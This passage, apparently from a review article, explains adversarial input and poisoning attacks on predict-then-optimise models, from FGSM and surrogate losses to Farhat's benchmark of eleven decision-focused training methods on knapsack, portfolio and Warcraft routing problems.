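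Elmachtoub and Grigas show that in the simplest two-class problem, SPO+ is the same as the hinge loss, which support vector machines use to separate two classes. Support vector machines also penalise large weights, so scaling up the weights to gain a margin increases the penalty. Adding a similar penalty to SPO+ should favour a larger robustness radius, at least for linear models. It is less clear how much this would help a neural network, or a model that cannot reach zero loss on most of its training examples.

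### Four measures of an attack's effect

Farhat uses four measures, each an average over the test cases. The table shows them for models A and B at d = 0.5, with prediction errors measured as straight-line distances.

| Measure | What it compares | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error against the truth | Predictions under attack and true costs | 0.51 (0 before) | 2.02 (2.33 before) |
| Change in prediction | Predictions under attack and on the clean input | 0.51 | 0.51 |
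| Relative regret | Regret under attack and the best possible cost | 0% | 25% |
| Change in relative regret | Relative regret under attack and on the clean input, ignoring the sign | 0 points | 25 points |

The error against the truth combines the attack's effect with errors the model was already making. By this measure, the attack improves model B.

The change in prediction isolates the attack's effect on the model's output, but it doesn't account for where the decision boundaries are, so models A and B get the same score. It also depends on the scale of the predictions. If model A's predictions were ten times larger, the change would be 5.1 instead of 0.51, although the decision would flip at the same point.

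Relative regret measures the cost of the decision, but it needs a clean baseline, because a model that always loses 25% would have the same score under attack as model B. It also misses decisions that almost changed. At d = 0.2, models A and B both have zero regret, but lowering the reading by slightly more than another 0.05 would make model B send the lorry down the wrong road. Testing several budgets reveals such differences.

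Dividing by the optimal value can also let cases with a small optimum dominate the average. A one-hour loss counts as 25% when the best trip takes four hours, but 100% when it takes one hour. If the optimum is zero, relative regret is undefined. This happened in Farhat's portfolio problem when every asset had a negative return and the best decision was to invest nothing, so Farhat reported absolute regret there instead.

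The fourth measure, the change in relative regret, accounts for the clean baseline but treats improvement and harm alike. Suppose an attack raises relative regret from 0 to 25% in one case and lowers it from 25% to 0 in another. Average relative regret is 12.5% both before and after the attack, so it doesn't show that both decisions changed. The fourth measure averages 25 points, which shows the instability but not that one of the two changes was an improvement.

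An attack on prediction error can cause such an improvement. Suppose a model predicts (6.0, 5.8) and wrongly chooses the motorway. Both predictions are too high, so the attacker can increase the error by raising the congestion reading. Raising it by 0.5 gives predictions of (6.1, 6.3). The MSE rises from 2.32 to 3.05, but the lorry switches to the coast road and regret falls from one hour to zero. Reporting the signed change in regret and the share of decisions that changed would show the improvement.

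### Ties between decisions

At d = 0.25, model B predicts 5.95 hours for both roads. A solver that picks the first road on its list might choose the coast and have zero regret, while another might choose the motorway and lose an hour. The worst-case rule of Elmachtoub and Grigas counts the lost hour in either case. Farhat instead assumes a solver with a fixed rule for breaking ties, so the result can depend on that rule.

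A fixed rule for breaking ties can also make a fragile model look good. If a model predicts the same time for both roads and the solver picks the faster one, regret on clean inputs is zero. But the robustness radius may also be zero, since any change that makes the slower road look even slightly faster alters the decision. Exact ties are unlikely when predictions can take any value, but more plausible when a model's final step turns negative outputs into zeros, as in the network Farhat uses for finding routes on maps.

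By contrast, a tie in the true costs can make a changed decision harmless. If both roads really take four hours, an attacker can switch the lorry from one to the other without causing any loss. Counting changed decisions would then overstate the harm, whereas regret would correctly stay at zero. In their work on copying models, Elmachtoub and colleagues accept any decision that is optimal for the predicted costs, to avoid depending on an arbitrary choice. In an attack test, calculating regret for both the best and the worst of these decisions would show how much of the result depends on the solver's tie-breaking.

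## How attacks on the decision are computed

The simplest way to compute an input attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy developed for image classifiers. Farhat adapted it to predict-then-optimise as a prediction-focused attack and a decision-focused attack.

### The fast gradient sign method

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower a loss. FGSM keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the features to raise the loss, in four steps:

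1. Run the model on the clean features z to get the predicted costs.
2. Compute a loss J from the predicted costs and the true costs.
3. Calculate the slope of J with respect to each feature.
4. Move each feature by the full budget ε, upwards if its slope is positive and downwards if it is negative.

In symbols, the altered features are

z + ε · sign(∇J)

where ∇J is the list of slopes and "sign" turns each slope into 1, −1 or 0. If J were a straight-line function of the features, no other change of at most ε per feature would raise it more. Real losses curve, so the method works best for small budgets. Farhat used 0.01, 0.1 and 0.15.

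The prediction-focused attack uses prediction error, such as MSE, as J. The decision-focused attack should use regret, but regret has no usable gradient, so a surrogate loss replaces it.

The two attacks can differ greatly on Model B from the previous section. It predicts 6.0 hours for the coast road and 6.2 for the motorway, when the true times are 4 and 5. Raising the congestion reading by one unit adds 0.2 hours to the coast road prediction and one hour to the motorway prediction. Both predictions are too high, so the prediction-focused attack raises the reading. With ε = 0.5, the predictions become (6.1, 6.7) and the MSE rises from 2.72 to 3.65. The lorry stays on the coast road, and the predicted gap widens from 0.2 to 0.6 hours, which makes the decision harder to flip.

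The decision-focused attack uses SPO+ as the surrogate and lowers the reading instead. Here SPO+ equals max(0, 1 − 2 × predicted gap), and the gap shrinks when the reading falls. As shown earlier, lowering the reading by 0.5 sends the lorry down the slower motorway, even though it reduces the MSE.

For a linear model, m(z) = Mz + b, with predicted costs ĉ and true costs c, the slopes for the two attacks are proportional to

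prediction-focused: Mᵀ(ĉ − c)

decision-focused, with SPO+: Mᵀ(x*(c) − x*(2ĉ − c))

Both attacks depend on M, which describes how the predictions respond to the features. The prediction-focused attack combines M with the existing prediction errors. The decision-focused attack combines M with the difference between the right decision and the decision that would follow if every prediction error were twice as large. The second decision uses 2ĉ − c, which equals c + 2(ĉ − c), where ĉ is the prediction and c is the true value.

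### How a poor surrogate hides a weakness

The gradient of regret is zero almost everywhere. FGSM uses the sign of the gradient to change the input, so without a surrogate it leaves the input unchanged, whatever the budget.

A surrogate can also be flat. Model C predicts (14, 15), which is ten hours too long for each road. Doubling its errors gives (24, 25), and the coast road is still faster, so SPO+ and its slope are both zero. The decision-focused attack therefore changes nothing, even with a budget of 1.5. The prediction-focused attack raises the reading, which widens the gap between the two predicted times. Regret would be zero in both tests, although lowering the reading by 1.5 gives (13.7, 13.5) and makes the lorry's trip an hour longer. Researchers on image classifiers call this kind of false security gradient masking.

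The scale of the predictions can have a similar effect, because surrogates based on random noise lose their slope when the predictions are very large compared with the noise. Scaling up a linear model's predictions could therefore make an attack that uses one of these surrogates fail without making the model more robust. A small but nonzero slope doesn't weaken FGSM, which uses only the sign.

This complicates comparisons between training methods. Farhat attacked each decision-focused model through the surrogate from its own training, so low regret under attack could be due to either a robust model or an uninformative gradient. The two-stage model has no such surrogate, and Farhat tested it only with the prediction-focused attack. SPO+ needs only the predictions, the true costs and a solver, so a tester could also use it to attack a two-stage model. The comparison would be fairer if testers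 attacked every model through several surrogates and kept the worst result for each model.

Kuiper provides some evidence on how closely surrogates follow regret. The experiments used models with a single adjustable parameter, for which regret can be calculated exactly at every value. A graph of regret against the parameter consists of flat steps, one for each decision the model can lead to. Kuiper then located the minima of four surrogates on knapsack, shortest-path and travelling-salesperson problems: SPO+, the smoothed solver of Wilder and colleagues, a loss based on random noise, and CaVE, which measures the angle between the predicted costs and the cone of the right decision.

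In about half of the instances, each surrogate led to a step that was not even a local minimum of regret, so a short move to one side would have given a better decision. This count favours surrogates with several minima, because Kuiper kept the best one. The surrogates did worse as the number of steps grew. They also tended to fail on different instances, so taking the best of the four each time found the lowest step far more often than any single surrogate did.

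The result comes only from one-parameter models. Such a model often cannot reach zero regret, and Kuiper thinks this explains some of the misses on larger problems. Kuiper also varied the model's parameter and looked for low regret, whereas an attacker varies the input and looks for high regret. Regret would still have the same stepped shape along one input feature of a linear model, because each predicted cost is a straight-line function of that feature, just as it is of the parameter. But the experiments do not show how often an attack through these surrogates would fail.

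### Iterated, gradient-free and transferred attacks

FGSM calculates the slopes once, at the clean input. An iterated attack takes many smaller steps, recalculating the slopes after each one and moving the input back within the budget whenever it goes outside. According to *Limitations of Data-Based Decision Making* (Kinsey, 2024), one-step attacks are imprecise and fairly easy to defend against, while iterated attacks can be unstable or get stuck where no small step helps.

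*Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning* (Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas, 2026) compares one-step and iterated attacks on training data. In a survey of 152 soil samples, frequent flooding was associated with higher zinc levels, with an estimated effect of 0.42. The attacker tried to bring this estimate to zero by deleting samples. The one-step attack ranked all the samples once by their influence and had not reached zero after 40 deletions. Two iterated attacks came close to zero with 20. The one-step attack's ranking becomes outdated as deletions change the estimate.

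Taking more gradient steps does not help if the loss is flat at the starting point, but starting from a random point may. For model C with a budget of 1.5, the SPO+ loss begins to slope once the reading is more than 0.625 below its clean value. About 29% of random starting points within the budget are that low, and following the slope from there leads the attack to a reading that makes the model choose the wrong road. Five random starts would find this failure about 82% of the time.

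An attacker can also avoid surrogates by choosing a harmful decision in advance and lowering its predicted cost relative to that of the current decision. This predicted gap is a smooth function of the model's output, so the attacker can use ordinary model gradients. For model C, the gradient immediately shows that the attacker should lower the reading. DeepFool, an iterated attack on image classifiers that Kinsey describes, works in a similar way. It treats the model as linear, takes the smallest step that would change the label, and repeats until the label changes. For decisions, the size of that step is the ratio of predicted gap to sensitivity from the previous section. Choosing the target is difficult when there are many possible decisions. Farhat's benchmark used only the one-step method, so it did not measure how much damage these attacks would do.

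A gradient-free attack tries many altered inputs and keeps those that work best. In one example from Kinsey's review, a genetic algorithm that could change only one pixel per image altered the classification of 67% of images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and 16% in the larger ImageNet. Against an optimiser, such an attack can measure regret directly, so it needs no surrogate. But each trial requires another run of the solver, and all trials within one cone give the same regret. The search could be slow for Farhat's electricity problem, which has 384 input numbers.

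In a transferred attack, the attacker computes the change on a substitute model and uses it against the real one. This often works for images, even when the two networks have different designs or training data. Telikani and Gandomi (2026), in *An Adversarial Nested Bandit Approach for Neural Contextual Bandits*, built a substitute for a system that repeatedly picks one of several options and learns from the reward. The attacker sees only the inputs and the choices, and uses them to estimate the system's expected rewards and uncertainty. The attacker then runs an iterated attack on this estimate, refitting the estimate as the system learns. On three datasets, the system's total regret was up to 2.8 times as high as under rival attacks. The setting is close to predict-then-optimise, but it has no separate solver and the model keeps changing.

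### What the attacker needs to know

| Attack | Access to the model | Use of the true costs |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction-focused FGSM | Gradient of the predictions | To measure prediction error |
| Decision-focused FGSM | Gradient of the predictions, a surrogate and usually a solver | To compute the surrogate |
| Iterated versions | The same, at every step | The same |
| Attack towards a chosen decision | Gradient of the predictions and the list of possible decisions | Only to check that the target is harmful |
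| Gradient-free attack | Decisions for many trial inputs | To compute the regret of each trial |
| Transferred attack | Enough data to build a substitute | Depends on the attack used on the substitute |

A real attacker usually doesn't know the true costs. If the attacker uses the model's clean prediction in their place, the squared error at the clean input is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is zero and a one-step attack has no direction to follow. The gradient of SPO+ is also zero there whenever the best decision is unique. The attacker then needs a random start or a chosen target.

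The substitute can also cause the attacker to misjudge the damage. By model B's own predictions, sending the lorry down the motorway adds only 0.2 hours, when it really adds an hour. An attacker might therefore choose a target that looks more harmful but does less harm. A separate forecast trained on past data would not rely on the victim's errors, though it would have its own. Such data can be easy to find, and the Irish electricity data in Farhat's benchmark are public.

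Someone testing their own model can use past data with known costs to look for the worst case. This gives the tester an advantage over most attackers, but it does not make up for a weak surrogate.

### Copying a model from its decisions

Many services return a decision but hide the predictions behind it. Elmachtoub and colleagues show how an attacker could still copy a linear prediction model by submitting inputs and recording the decisions. The attacker first uses inverse optimisation to find a model under which every recorded decision would be optimal. Many models usually fit, so the attacker submits new inputs near the current copy's decision boundaries. If the real system returns a different decision from the copy, the new decision rules out that copy. The attacker then refits the model and repeats the process.

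Whether an attacker can recover the predictive model from its decisions depends on the feasible set. Suppose a system can accept or reject each of five items independently. It accepts an item whenever the predicted cost is negative, so its decisions reveal the sign of each cost but not how the costs compare. Multiplying one item's predicted costs by ten would not change any decision. If the items compete for a limited budget, the decisions depend on their relative costs. For such a problem, Elmachtoub and colleagues prove that a linear copy that makes the same decisions as the original on every input must be a positive multiple of it.

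They measured the angle between the copied and original cost vectors. On synthetic problems with a shared budget, sampling near the boundaries brought the median angle close to zero within three rounds. Sampling in random directions did about as well with few features but clearly worse with 15 or 20. With ten features and five items, all the adaptive strategies they tried reached angles close to zero after 3,000 queries. They also tested the attack on a video-recommendation task with 18 user features and five types of video.

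A copy like this is enough for an attack towards a chosen decision, because multiplying the predictions by a positive number does not change the signs of the predicted gap's slopes. It is less useful for the two forms of FGSM, which compare the predictions with the true costs. If a copy's predictions were a tenth of model B's, for example, they would look too low instead of too high, and the prediction-focused attack would lower the congestion reading instead of raising it. The copy does not reveal the true costs either, and Elmachtoub and colleagues did not use it for an input attack. Their theory assumes a linear model and an attacker who can submit any input. A recommendation service might answer 3,000 queries in an afternoon, but a grid operator that publishes one schedule a day would take more than eight years to answer as many.

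### Poisoning as a nested optimisation problem

A poisoning attack is harder to compute, because the attacker has to work out how each change to the training data will affect the finished model. Let δᵢ be the change to the features of training example i. The attacker looks for changes δ₁, …, δ_N, each within a budget, that do the most harm through the following chain:

- the weights w minimise the training loss on the altered examples (zᵢ + δᵢ, cᵢ);
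- the model with those weights predicts costs for a target input;
- the solver returns the best decision for those predictions.

For each set of changes it tries, the attacker must train a model and then solve an optimisation problem. If the victim uses decision-focused learning, training the model also requires solving an optimisation problem for each example.

Kinsey, Tuck and colleagues (2022) first published experiments on this problem in *An Exploration of Poisoning Attacks on Data-Based Decision Making*, and Kinsey's dissertation also includes them. They compute the gradient of the attacker's goal with respect to the training data by differentiating through every stage from the data to the decision. For the training stage, they treat each step's new weights as a function of the old weights and the data, and differentiate through all the steps in order. The result is called a meta-gradient.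 For the solver, they differentiate the equations that any optimum must satisfy. The attack then changes the data slightly, brings the changes back within the budget, trains a new model and repeats the process.

The experiments covered a two-stage model, a decision-focused model, and a network that maps features straight to a decision without a solver, which Kinsey calls the simple joint approach. The researchers used this network mainly as a substitute on which they could prepare attacks with less computation. They attacked it with MetaPoison, a method from computer vision that computes meta-gradients over a few training steps and averages them across several partly trained models.

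All three tasks had a quadratic term in the objective, so the decisions shifted gradually and had usable derivatives. The experiments therefore do not show how well the method would work on discrete problems, where the solver's gradient is zero almost everywhere.

The synthetic-data experiments used training sets of 250 or 750 examples and averaged results over five random seeds. Attacks prepared on the simple joint network barely harmed that network and had no consistent effect on the other two models. Attacks prepared on the two-stage model were much more effective against that model and the decision-focused one. Direct attacks on the decision-focused model sometimes worked well but were unreliable. Adding constraints to the optimisation problem changed the results, but with no clear trend.

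**Portfolios.** The models chose among 50 S&P 500 stocks over 500 time steps. The attacker altered the raw price history, which changed the features as well as the returns and correlations the models learned to predict. Attacks prepared on the two-stage model often transferred to the decision-focused one. On average, direct attacks did more harm to the decision-focused model than to the two-stage model.

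In the matching task, the models paired scientific papers by predicting citations from keywords. The papers came from Cora, a collection of 2,708, split into 27 groups with 50 papers on each side. Again, attacks on the two-stage model transferred, and the decision-focused model seemed more vulnerable to direct attack.

Kinsey attributes the greater harm in the last two tasks largely to the decision-focused model's higher utility without an attack. In the matching task, that utility was between 2.65 and 4.59, compared with 2.37 to 2.90 for the two-stage model. A model that starts with higher utility can lose more of it without ending up with worse decisions.

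Larger budgets often led to weaker attacks, especially against decision-focused models. The best possible attack cannot get weaker as the budget grows, since a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does. The search must have missed stronger attacks, so the measured harm is only a lower bound on the possible harm. The difficulty of attacking decision-focused models directly is therefore weak evidence that they are robust.

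Direct attacks are difficult partly because of the computation they require. Suppose training makes 100 passes over 250 examples. Two-stage training doesn't call the solver, so each round of the attack needs only one solution, for the target input. With decision-focused training, each round needs 25,000 solutions, and the attacker must also compute the solver's second derivatives. Small numerical errors build up, and gradients can vanish or become enormous. Kinsey concludes that direct attacks are unlikely to be practical in many settings.

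To avoid this computation, an attacker can use transfer, which means training a two-stage model, poisoning its data and hoping that the same data will harm a decision-focused model. However, the attacker in these experiments had a great deal of access, since it could alter every training example and knew the optimisation problem.

### Poisoning aimed at a chosen decision

Naveiro and colleagues design their attack to make the victim choose a particular action, rather than to cause the greatest possible loss. The victim is a Bayesian decision-maker, who combines prior beliefs with data and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. The attacker can delete or duplicate a few observations. For every other action, the attacker calculates its expected utility to the victim minus that of the target action, then changes the data until all these differences are negative. The attacker can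 calculate the differences using only random samples from the victim's updated beliefs. The attacker must know the data, the model and the utility function, but doesn't need to know the true outcome.

In one experiment, a regulator must decide whether to require radon protection for a home in Lake County, Minnesota. The protection costs 2,000 monetary units. The expected health cost of doing nothing, estimated from data on 919 homes, is about 2,188, so the regulator should require protection. Deleting seven homes, less than 1% of the data, lowered the estimate to 1,976 and reversed the decision. All seven were in other counties, but they affected the estimate for Lake County because the model treats counties as similar and uses data from each to improve its estimates for the others.

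Naveiro and colleagues chose Lake County because the decision was already fairly close. According to the original data, the wrong choice costs about 188 units, or 9% of the price of the protection. The experiment shows that deleting very little data can flip a close decision, but not that so few deletions could cause a large loss. It also doesn't use decision-focused training or a neural network.

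### Attacks that make the optimisation fail

An attacker may also try to stop the solver from returning any decision. In *Beyond NaN*, Wong, Kinsey and colleagues (2022) study systems in which a neural network predicts part of the constraints. Suppose the constraints are x + y = 10 and x + 2y = 14, so the only solution is x = 6 and y = 4. If an altered input makes the network predict 1 instead of 2 as the coefficient of y in the second constraint, that constraint becomes x + y = 14, which contradicts the first and leaves no solution.

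The matrix of coefficients on the left-hand side has become singular, meaning its rows are no longer independent. Solvers can then return "not a number" (NaN), which marks an undefined result. A nearly singular matrix can also cause a failure because computers round numbers.

Wong and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the network's weights. They tried three ways of finding inputs that make the predicted matrix singular, so that the solver fails. The most reliable was to set one row or column of the predicted matrix to zero and use gradient descent to find an input that produces the altered matrix. The second method aimed for the nearest singular matrix, which should have been easier in theory, but rounding errors made the target non-singular again. The third followed the gradient of the condition number, which measures how close a matrix is to being singular, but it often stalled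 before the solver failed.

The attacks were tested on a synthetic assignment problem, on Sudoku puzzles presented as images, and on speed planning for a self-driving car. Some of the altered images looked much like the originals, but the attacker could submit any valid input. In the driving task, the solver could fail even without an attack. Wong and colleagues prevent these failures by adjusting the predicted matrix before it reaches the solver, to keep its condition number below a fixed limit.

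A failed optimisation is easier to notice than a bad route, and an operator can sometimes fall back on a safe default. A car on a motorway may have no safe default, because the safest action depends on the traffic around it. The attack applies only when the network predicts the constraint matrix. In the routing, knapsack and portfolio problems of Farhat's benchmark, the model predicts only costs or values, so an altered input cannot make the constraint matrix singular.

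## What a benchmark of eleven training methods found

Farhat's 2023 study compares eleven training methods under the two FGSM attacks, one aimed at prediction error and the other at regret. Ten of the methods are decision-focused, and the eleventh, two-stage learning, is the baseline. Farhat took the test problems and training settings from the survey by Mandi and colleagues, ran each method ten times, and attacked the trained models with budgets of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.15.

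### Methods and test problems

Most of the methods belong to families described earlier. The abbreviations are Farhat's, apart from a few spelled out here.

| Method | What the model trains on |
|---|---|
| Two-stage | Mean squared error |
| SPO | The SPO+ loss |
| QPTL | Regret, through a solver smoothed with a quadratic penalty |
| IntOpt | Regret, through a solver smoothed with a logarithmic penalty |
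| FY (Fenchel–Young) | A loss that brings the average decision under random noise closer to the right one |
| DBB | Regret, with a slope estimated by solving again after nudging the predictions |
| IMLE | The same as DBB, with random noise added |
| MAP | A contrastive loss |
| Pairwise | Ranking the right decision above stored alternatives by a set margin |
| Pairwise difference | Matching the predicted gaps between decisions to the true gaps |
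| Listwise | Ranking the whole pool of stored decisions |

The knapsack problem uses Irish electricity prices from November 2011 to December 2013. Each day's 48 half-hours are items with weights of 3, 5 or 7. An item's value is its electricity price times its weight, plus noise. The items weigh 240 in total, and the optimiser picks the most valuable set that fits within a capacity of 60 or 120.

In the portfolio problem, the optimiser divides money among assets to get the highest return within a limit on risk. The returns are synthetic, and a setting called the degree controls how nonlinearly they depend on the features. Farhat used degree 1, which is linear, and degree 16. The predictive models for both the knapsack and portfolio problems are linear.

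The third problem uses terrain maps of 12 × 12 or 24 × 24 squares from the video game Warcraft II. A convolutional neural network predicts from an image how hard each square is to cross, and the optimiser finds the easiest path between opposite corners. IntOpt cannot handle the portfolio problem's quadratic risk limit, which left ten methods for that problem. Both IntOpt and QPTL needed too much computation for the maps, which left nine.

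Farhat calls a model robust if its results change little from their starting point under both attacks. A model that makes poor decisions and goes on making equally poor ones therefore counts as robust. By this standard, the most stable methods were:

| Problem | Most stable decisions | Most stable predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Knapsack, capacity 60 | DBB, IMLE | FY, listwise, pairwise, MAP |
| Knapsack, capacity 120 | QPTL, two-stage, DBB, IMLE | FY, listwise, pairwise, MAP |
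| Portfolio, degree 1 | DBB, IMLE, FY | FY, MAP |
| Portfolio, degree 16 | FY, listwise | FY, listwise, MAP |
| Warcraft, both sizes | SPO, IMLE, DBB | FY, MAP |

### The knapsack results

Farhat found clearly fragile models only on the knapsack problem, and which models were fragile depended on the attack. Those with the lowest regret on clean inputs withstood the prediction-focused attack best and the decision-focused attack worst, while those with the highest clean regret did the opposite. For example, SPO did well under the prediction-focused attack and badly under the decision-focused one at both capacities. FY did the reverse at capacity 60.

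Farhat's explanation is that a model with low regret has learned which errors matter for the decision, so an attack that only enlarges the errors does it little harm. The decision-focused attack uses what the model has learned to target the errors that matter. It is less effective against a model that never found good decisions, because that model's surrogate is a poor guide to the best decision.

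Part of the reversal may simply reflect a ceiling on regret. No decision can be worse than the worst feasible one, so a model that starts with high regret has less room to get worse. Kinsey's poisoning experiments had a similar problem, since the better model could get worse by more. The ceiling would help explain the results of the decision-focused attack, but it can't explain why the prediction-focused attack did more damage to models with high regret.

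At both capacities, the methods with the most stable predictions were entirely different from those with the most stable decisions. The arithmetic of the attack suggests why. In the set-up of Mandi and colleagues, a single linear model with eight weights predicts the value of every half-hour from that half-hour's own eight features. The prediction-focused attack moves each feature by ε in whichever direction makes the error larger. If Farhat kept this set-up, every predicted value changes by exactly

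ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₈|)

where w₁ to w₈ are the model's weights. The value goes up if it was already too high and down if it was too low, but the size of the change is the same for all 48 items on every day. The change in prediction therefore measures only how large the weights are. Halving all the weights and the constant term would halve it without changing a single decision on the clean inputs, or the input change needed to flip one.

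The four methods with the most stable predictions all have losses that small predictions can satisfy. Any lead for the right decision satisfies MAP. In Farhat's settings for capacity 60, FY requires a lead larger than noise of strength 0.005, the listwise loss works with differences of a few thousandths, and the pairwise loss requires a margin of 10 in the total value of a whole selection. By comparison, the noise in a single item's true value has a standard deviation of 5. The pairwise difference loss, which ties the predicted gaps to the true ones, is not among the four. Small weights would fit this pattern well, though Farhat does not discuss them.

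All the models had large prediction errors on the knapsack problem even though their decisions were close to optimal. This can happen even when a problem has only one optimal solution, because the cone of predictions that lead to that solution includes many that are far from the truth. Farhat, however, takes the result as a sign that the knapsack problem has several optimal solutions.

### Portfolios and Warcraft maps

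On the portfolio problem, regret barely changed under either attack. Models with low regret did not show the weakness to the decision-focused attack that they had shown on the knapsack problem. Farhat attributes this to their low prediction error, which suggests that they found the best decisions by predicting the returns correctly.

The clean results make that explanation doubtful for some methods. Mandi and colleagues had already tested the methods on the same problem without an attack and found that DBB, IMLE, FY and QPTL had higher regret than two-stage learning. Yet DBB, IMLE and FY made the most stable decisions at degree 1, and FY was one of the two most stable methods at degree 16. Their decisions may have been stable but poor to begin with. Listwise is a better example of robustness at degree 16, where its average clean regret was lower than SPO's.

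Farhat reported the portfolio results as absolute regret, which also makes the attacks' effects look small. A typical asset in this problem returns about 0.1, so an attack that cost an investor a fifth of that return would raise absolute regret by only 0.02. On the knapsack, the same proportional loss would appear as 20%.

The shape of the feasible set is also a reason to expect small losses. The risk limit gives the set a curved boundary, so a small attack on a good prediction moves only a little money between assets, whereas a knapsack decision can change only by switching from one set of half-hours to another.

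On the Warcraft maps, all the methods were again fairly robust and had low prediction error, with the partial exception of MAP. Both attacks harmed MAP's decisions more than any other method's, and MAP also had the highest prediction error. Yet Farhat lists it among the methods with the most robust prediction quality. Both findings can be true if MAP's predictions were far from the truth but changed little under attack, as they would if the predicted costs were very small. A check on how much the predictions changed would then have passed MAP, even though its decisions were harmed most.

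SPO was among the most robust methods on the maps, and MAP was less robust. This difference agrees with the earlier theorem comparing the margins under SPO+ and a contrastive loss, although a neural network's response to a changed image could matter more than a difference in margin.

### Farhat's hypothesis

Based on these results, Farhat proposes that a decision-focused model is more vulnerable to input attacks when it reaches good decisions through predictions that are far from the truth than when it reaches the same decisions through accurate predictions. The knapsack models fit the first case, and most of the portfolio and Warcraft models fit the second. MAP provides the main support from within a single problem.

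The idea is plausible because an inaccurate model can predict a near-tie between options that are really far apart, but large errors do not always create near-ties, as model C showed. The effect of the errors depends on whether they shrink the gap between decisions relative to the model's sensitivity, which none of Farhat's four measures captures.

Prediction errors also can't be compared directly across the three problems, because the predicted values differ in scale. Even a bad model will have small errors when it predicts returns of about 0.1. The costs of Warcraft squares run from 0.8 to 9.2, and knapsack values are electricity prices multiplied by as much as 7. The knapsack would probably show the largest errors even if all the models were equally good at their tasks. Dividing each error by the spread of the true values would remove the effect of scale.

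Three problems would be a small sample even if their errors were comparable. Unlike the portfolios, the knapsack has discrete decisions, and unlike the maps, it has a linear predictor and real market data. Any of these differences could explain why only the knapsack had fragile models. Farhat says robustness is highly correlated with finding good decisions close to the truth, but bases this on comparing the plots and does not calculate a correlation. A stronger test would train many models on one problem, all with similar clean regret but different prediction errors, and see which were easier to flip.

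### How hard the attacks tried

Two-stage learning was among the most stable methods at capacity 120, but it faced only the prediction-focused attack, while the other methods faced two attacks. The benchmark therefore cannot show whether two-stage models are more or less robust than decision-focused ones to an attack on the decision.

The ten decision-focused methods did not face equally strong attacks either, because Farhat attacked each through the surrogate from its own training. DBB, for example, estimates a slope by adding a multiple of the true costs to the predicted ones, solving again and comparing the two decisions. If the model's decision is already right, the predicted and true costs lie in the same cone, so their sum does too, and the second decision is the same as the first. The estimated slope is then zero, and FGSM leaves the input unchanged.

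Model B predicts 6.0 hours for the coast road and 6.2 for the motorway, when the true times are 4 and 5. Adding a tenth of the true times to the predictions gives 6.4 and 6.7. The coast road is still faster, so an attack through DBB has no effect at any budget. The attack through SPO+ described earlier flips the same decision at a budget of 0.25.

DBB was among the methods with the most stable decisions in five of the six test cases. IMLE, which estimates its slope in much the same way but with added noise, was also among them in the same five cases. Some of their apparent robustness to the decision-focused attack could come from this flat surrogate. The surrogate can't explain how well they withstood the prediction-focused attack, which doesn't use it. On the knapsack, where a selection of half-hours is seldom exactly optimal, the slope may also have been zero less often than on the maps.

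SPO, by contrast, may have done poorly partly because it faced a better-targeted attack. On the knapsack, the slope of SPO+ is zero for any half-hour where the right decision matches the one that would follow from doubling the prediction errors. The attack therefore changes only the features of the remaining half-hours, where the choice is most in doubt.

The budgets are also hard to compare. In the portfolio problem, each feature has a standard deviation of 1, so a budget of 0.15 allows a change of 15% of a standard deviation. The same budget would be negligible for a load forecast in megawatts, and its effect on an image would depend on how the pixels are scaled. If a method looks fairly robust on the maps and fragile on the knapsack, the difference could therefore reflect different effective attack sizes. Farhat used only one-step attacks, so all the measured losses are lower bounds on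 the losses an attacker with the same budget could cause.

### Stronger attacks and later tests

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated Farhat's benchmark with the same or stronger attacks. Several other studies have tested parts of it in different settings.

*E2E-AT* (Xu, Wang and Teng, 2024) provides the clearest evidence that stronger attacks matter. They trained a neural network to forecast electricity demand so as to lower the cost of running a small power grid. The operator first schedules generators for the forecast demand, then corrects the schedule once the actual demand is known, which is expensive if there is too little power. Both steps are quadratic programs, so the attacker can compute real gradients through them and needs no surrogate. The attack took several steps from each of three random starting points and kept the worst result.

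The features in this experiment were scaled between 0 and 1. Without an attack, the average cost was 201.6. Attack budgets of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 raised it to 653.6, 1,188.5 and 1,792.1, so changing each feature by at most 3% of its range made the cost almost nine times as high. On 15 samples, Xu and colleagues also used integer programming to find the exact worst possible input change. That change raised the cost more than an attack with 30 gradient steps did, so testing with even a long iterated attack had understated the danger.

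These figures show that a decision-focused model can be very fragile at budgets no larger than Farhat's. The experiment had no ordinary accuracy-trained model for comparison, so the fragility cannot be attributed to decision-focused training. The heavy penalty for power shortages would probably make any forecaster's errors expensive. The experiment also measured total cost rather than regret.

*Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (Kortmann and Cramer, 2026) tests two attacks on a forecaster trained for accuracy. A neural network predicts the next day's German electricity prices from forecasts of demand, wind and sunshine and from the previous day's prices. A factory then schedules its production for the cheapest hours. The attacker does not know the true prices, so the attack meant to raise prediction error moves away from the model's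 own clean forecast, with a little random noise added to give it a direction. The other attack aims for a mirror image of the forecast, in which expensive hours look cheap and vice versa. Both attacks take ten steps.

The attack on prediction error changed the forecasts two to three times as much as the mirror attack, but the mirror attack cost the factory more. The attack on prediction error often shifted the whole day's forecast prices up or down together, which leaves the cheapest schedule unchanged because the factory has to use the same total amount of electricity under any schedule. Mirroring the prices changes their order, which can change the cheapest schedule. The result confirms, with an iterated attack and a realistic scheduling problem, that ranking two attacks by prediction error can place the less harmful one higher.

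Kortmann and Cramer judged that a person might overlook input changes of up to about 0.1 standard deviations. At that limit, the factory kept about 90% of its savings from flexible scheduling. At 0.5 standard deviations, the mirror attack wiped out the savings of the most flexible factories, which had been 8.3% of their electricity costs. More flexible factories lost more because their schedules followed the false prices more closely. The mirror attack is a rule of thumb, so a search for the costliest schedule might do more harm with input changes of the same size.

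*Decision-Focused Learning in Network Interdiction Games* (Hartmann and Naghizadeh, 2026) is the closest later test of Farhat's hypothesis, although its adversary changes the roads instead of the model's input. The police first add delays to a few roads. A smuggler, who can see the delays, then predicts each road's usual travel time, adds the delays to the predictions, and chooses the fastest route.

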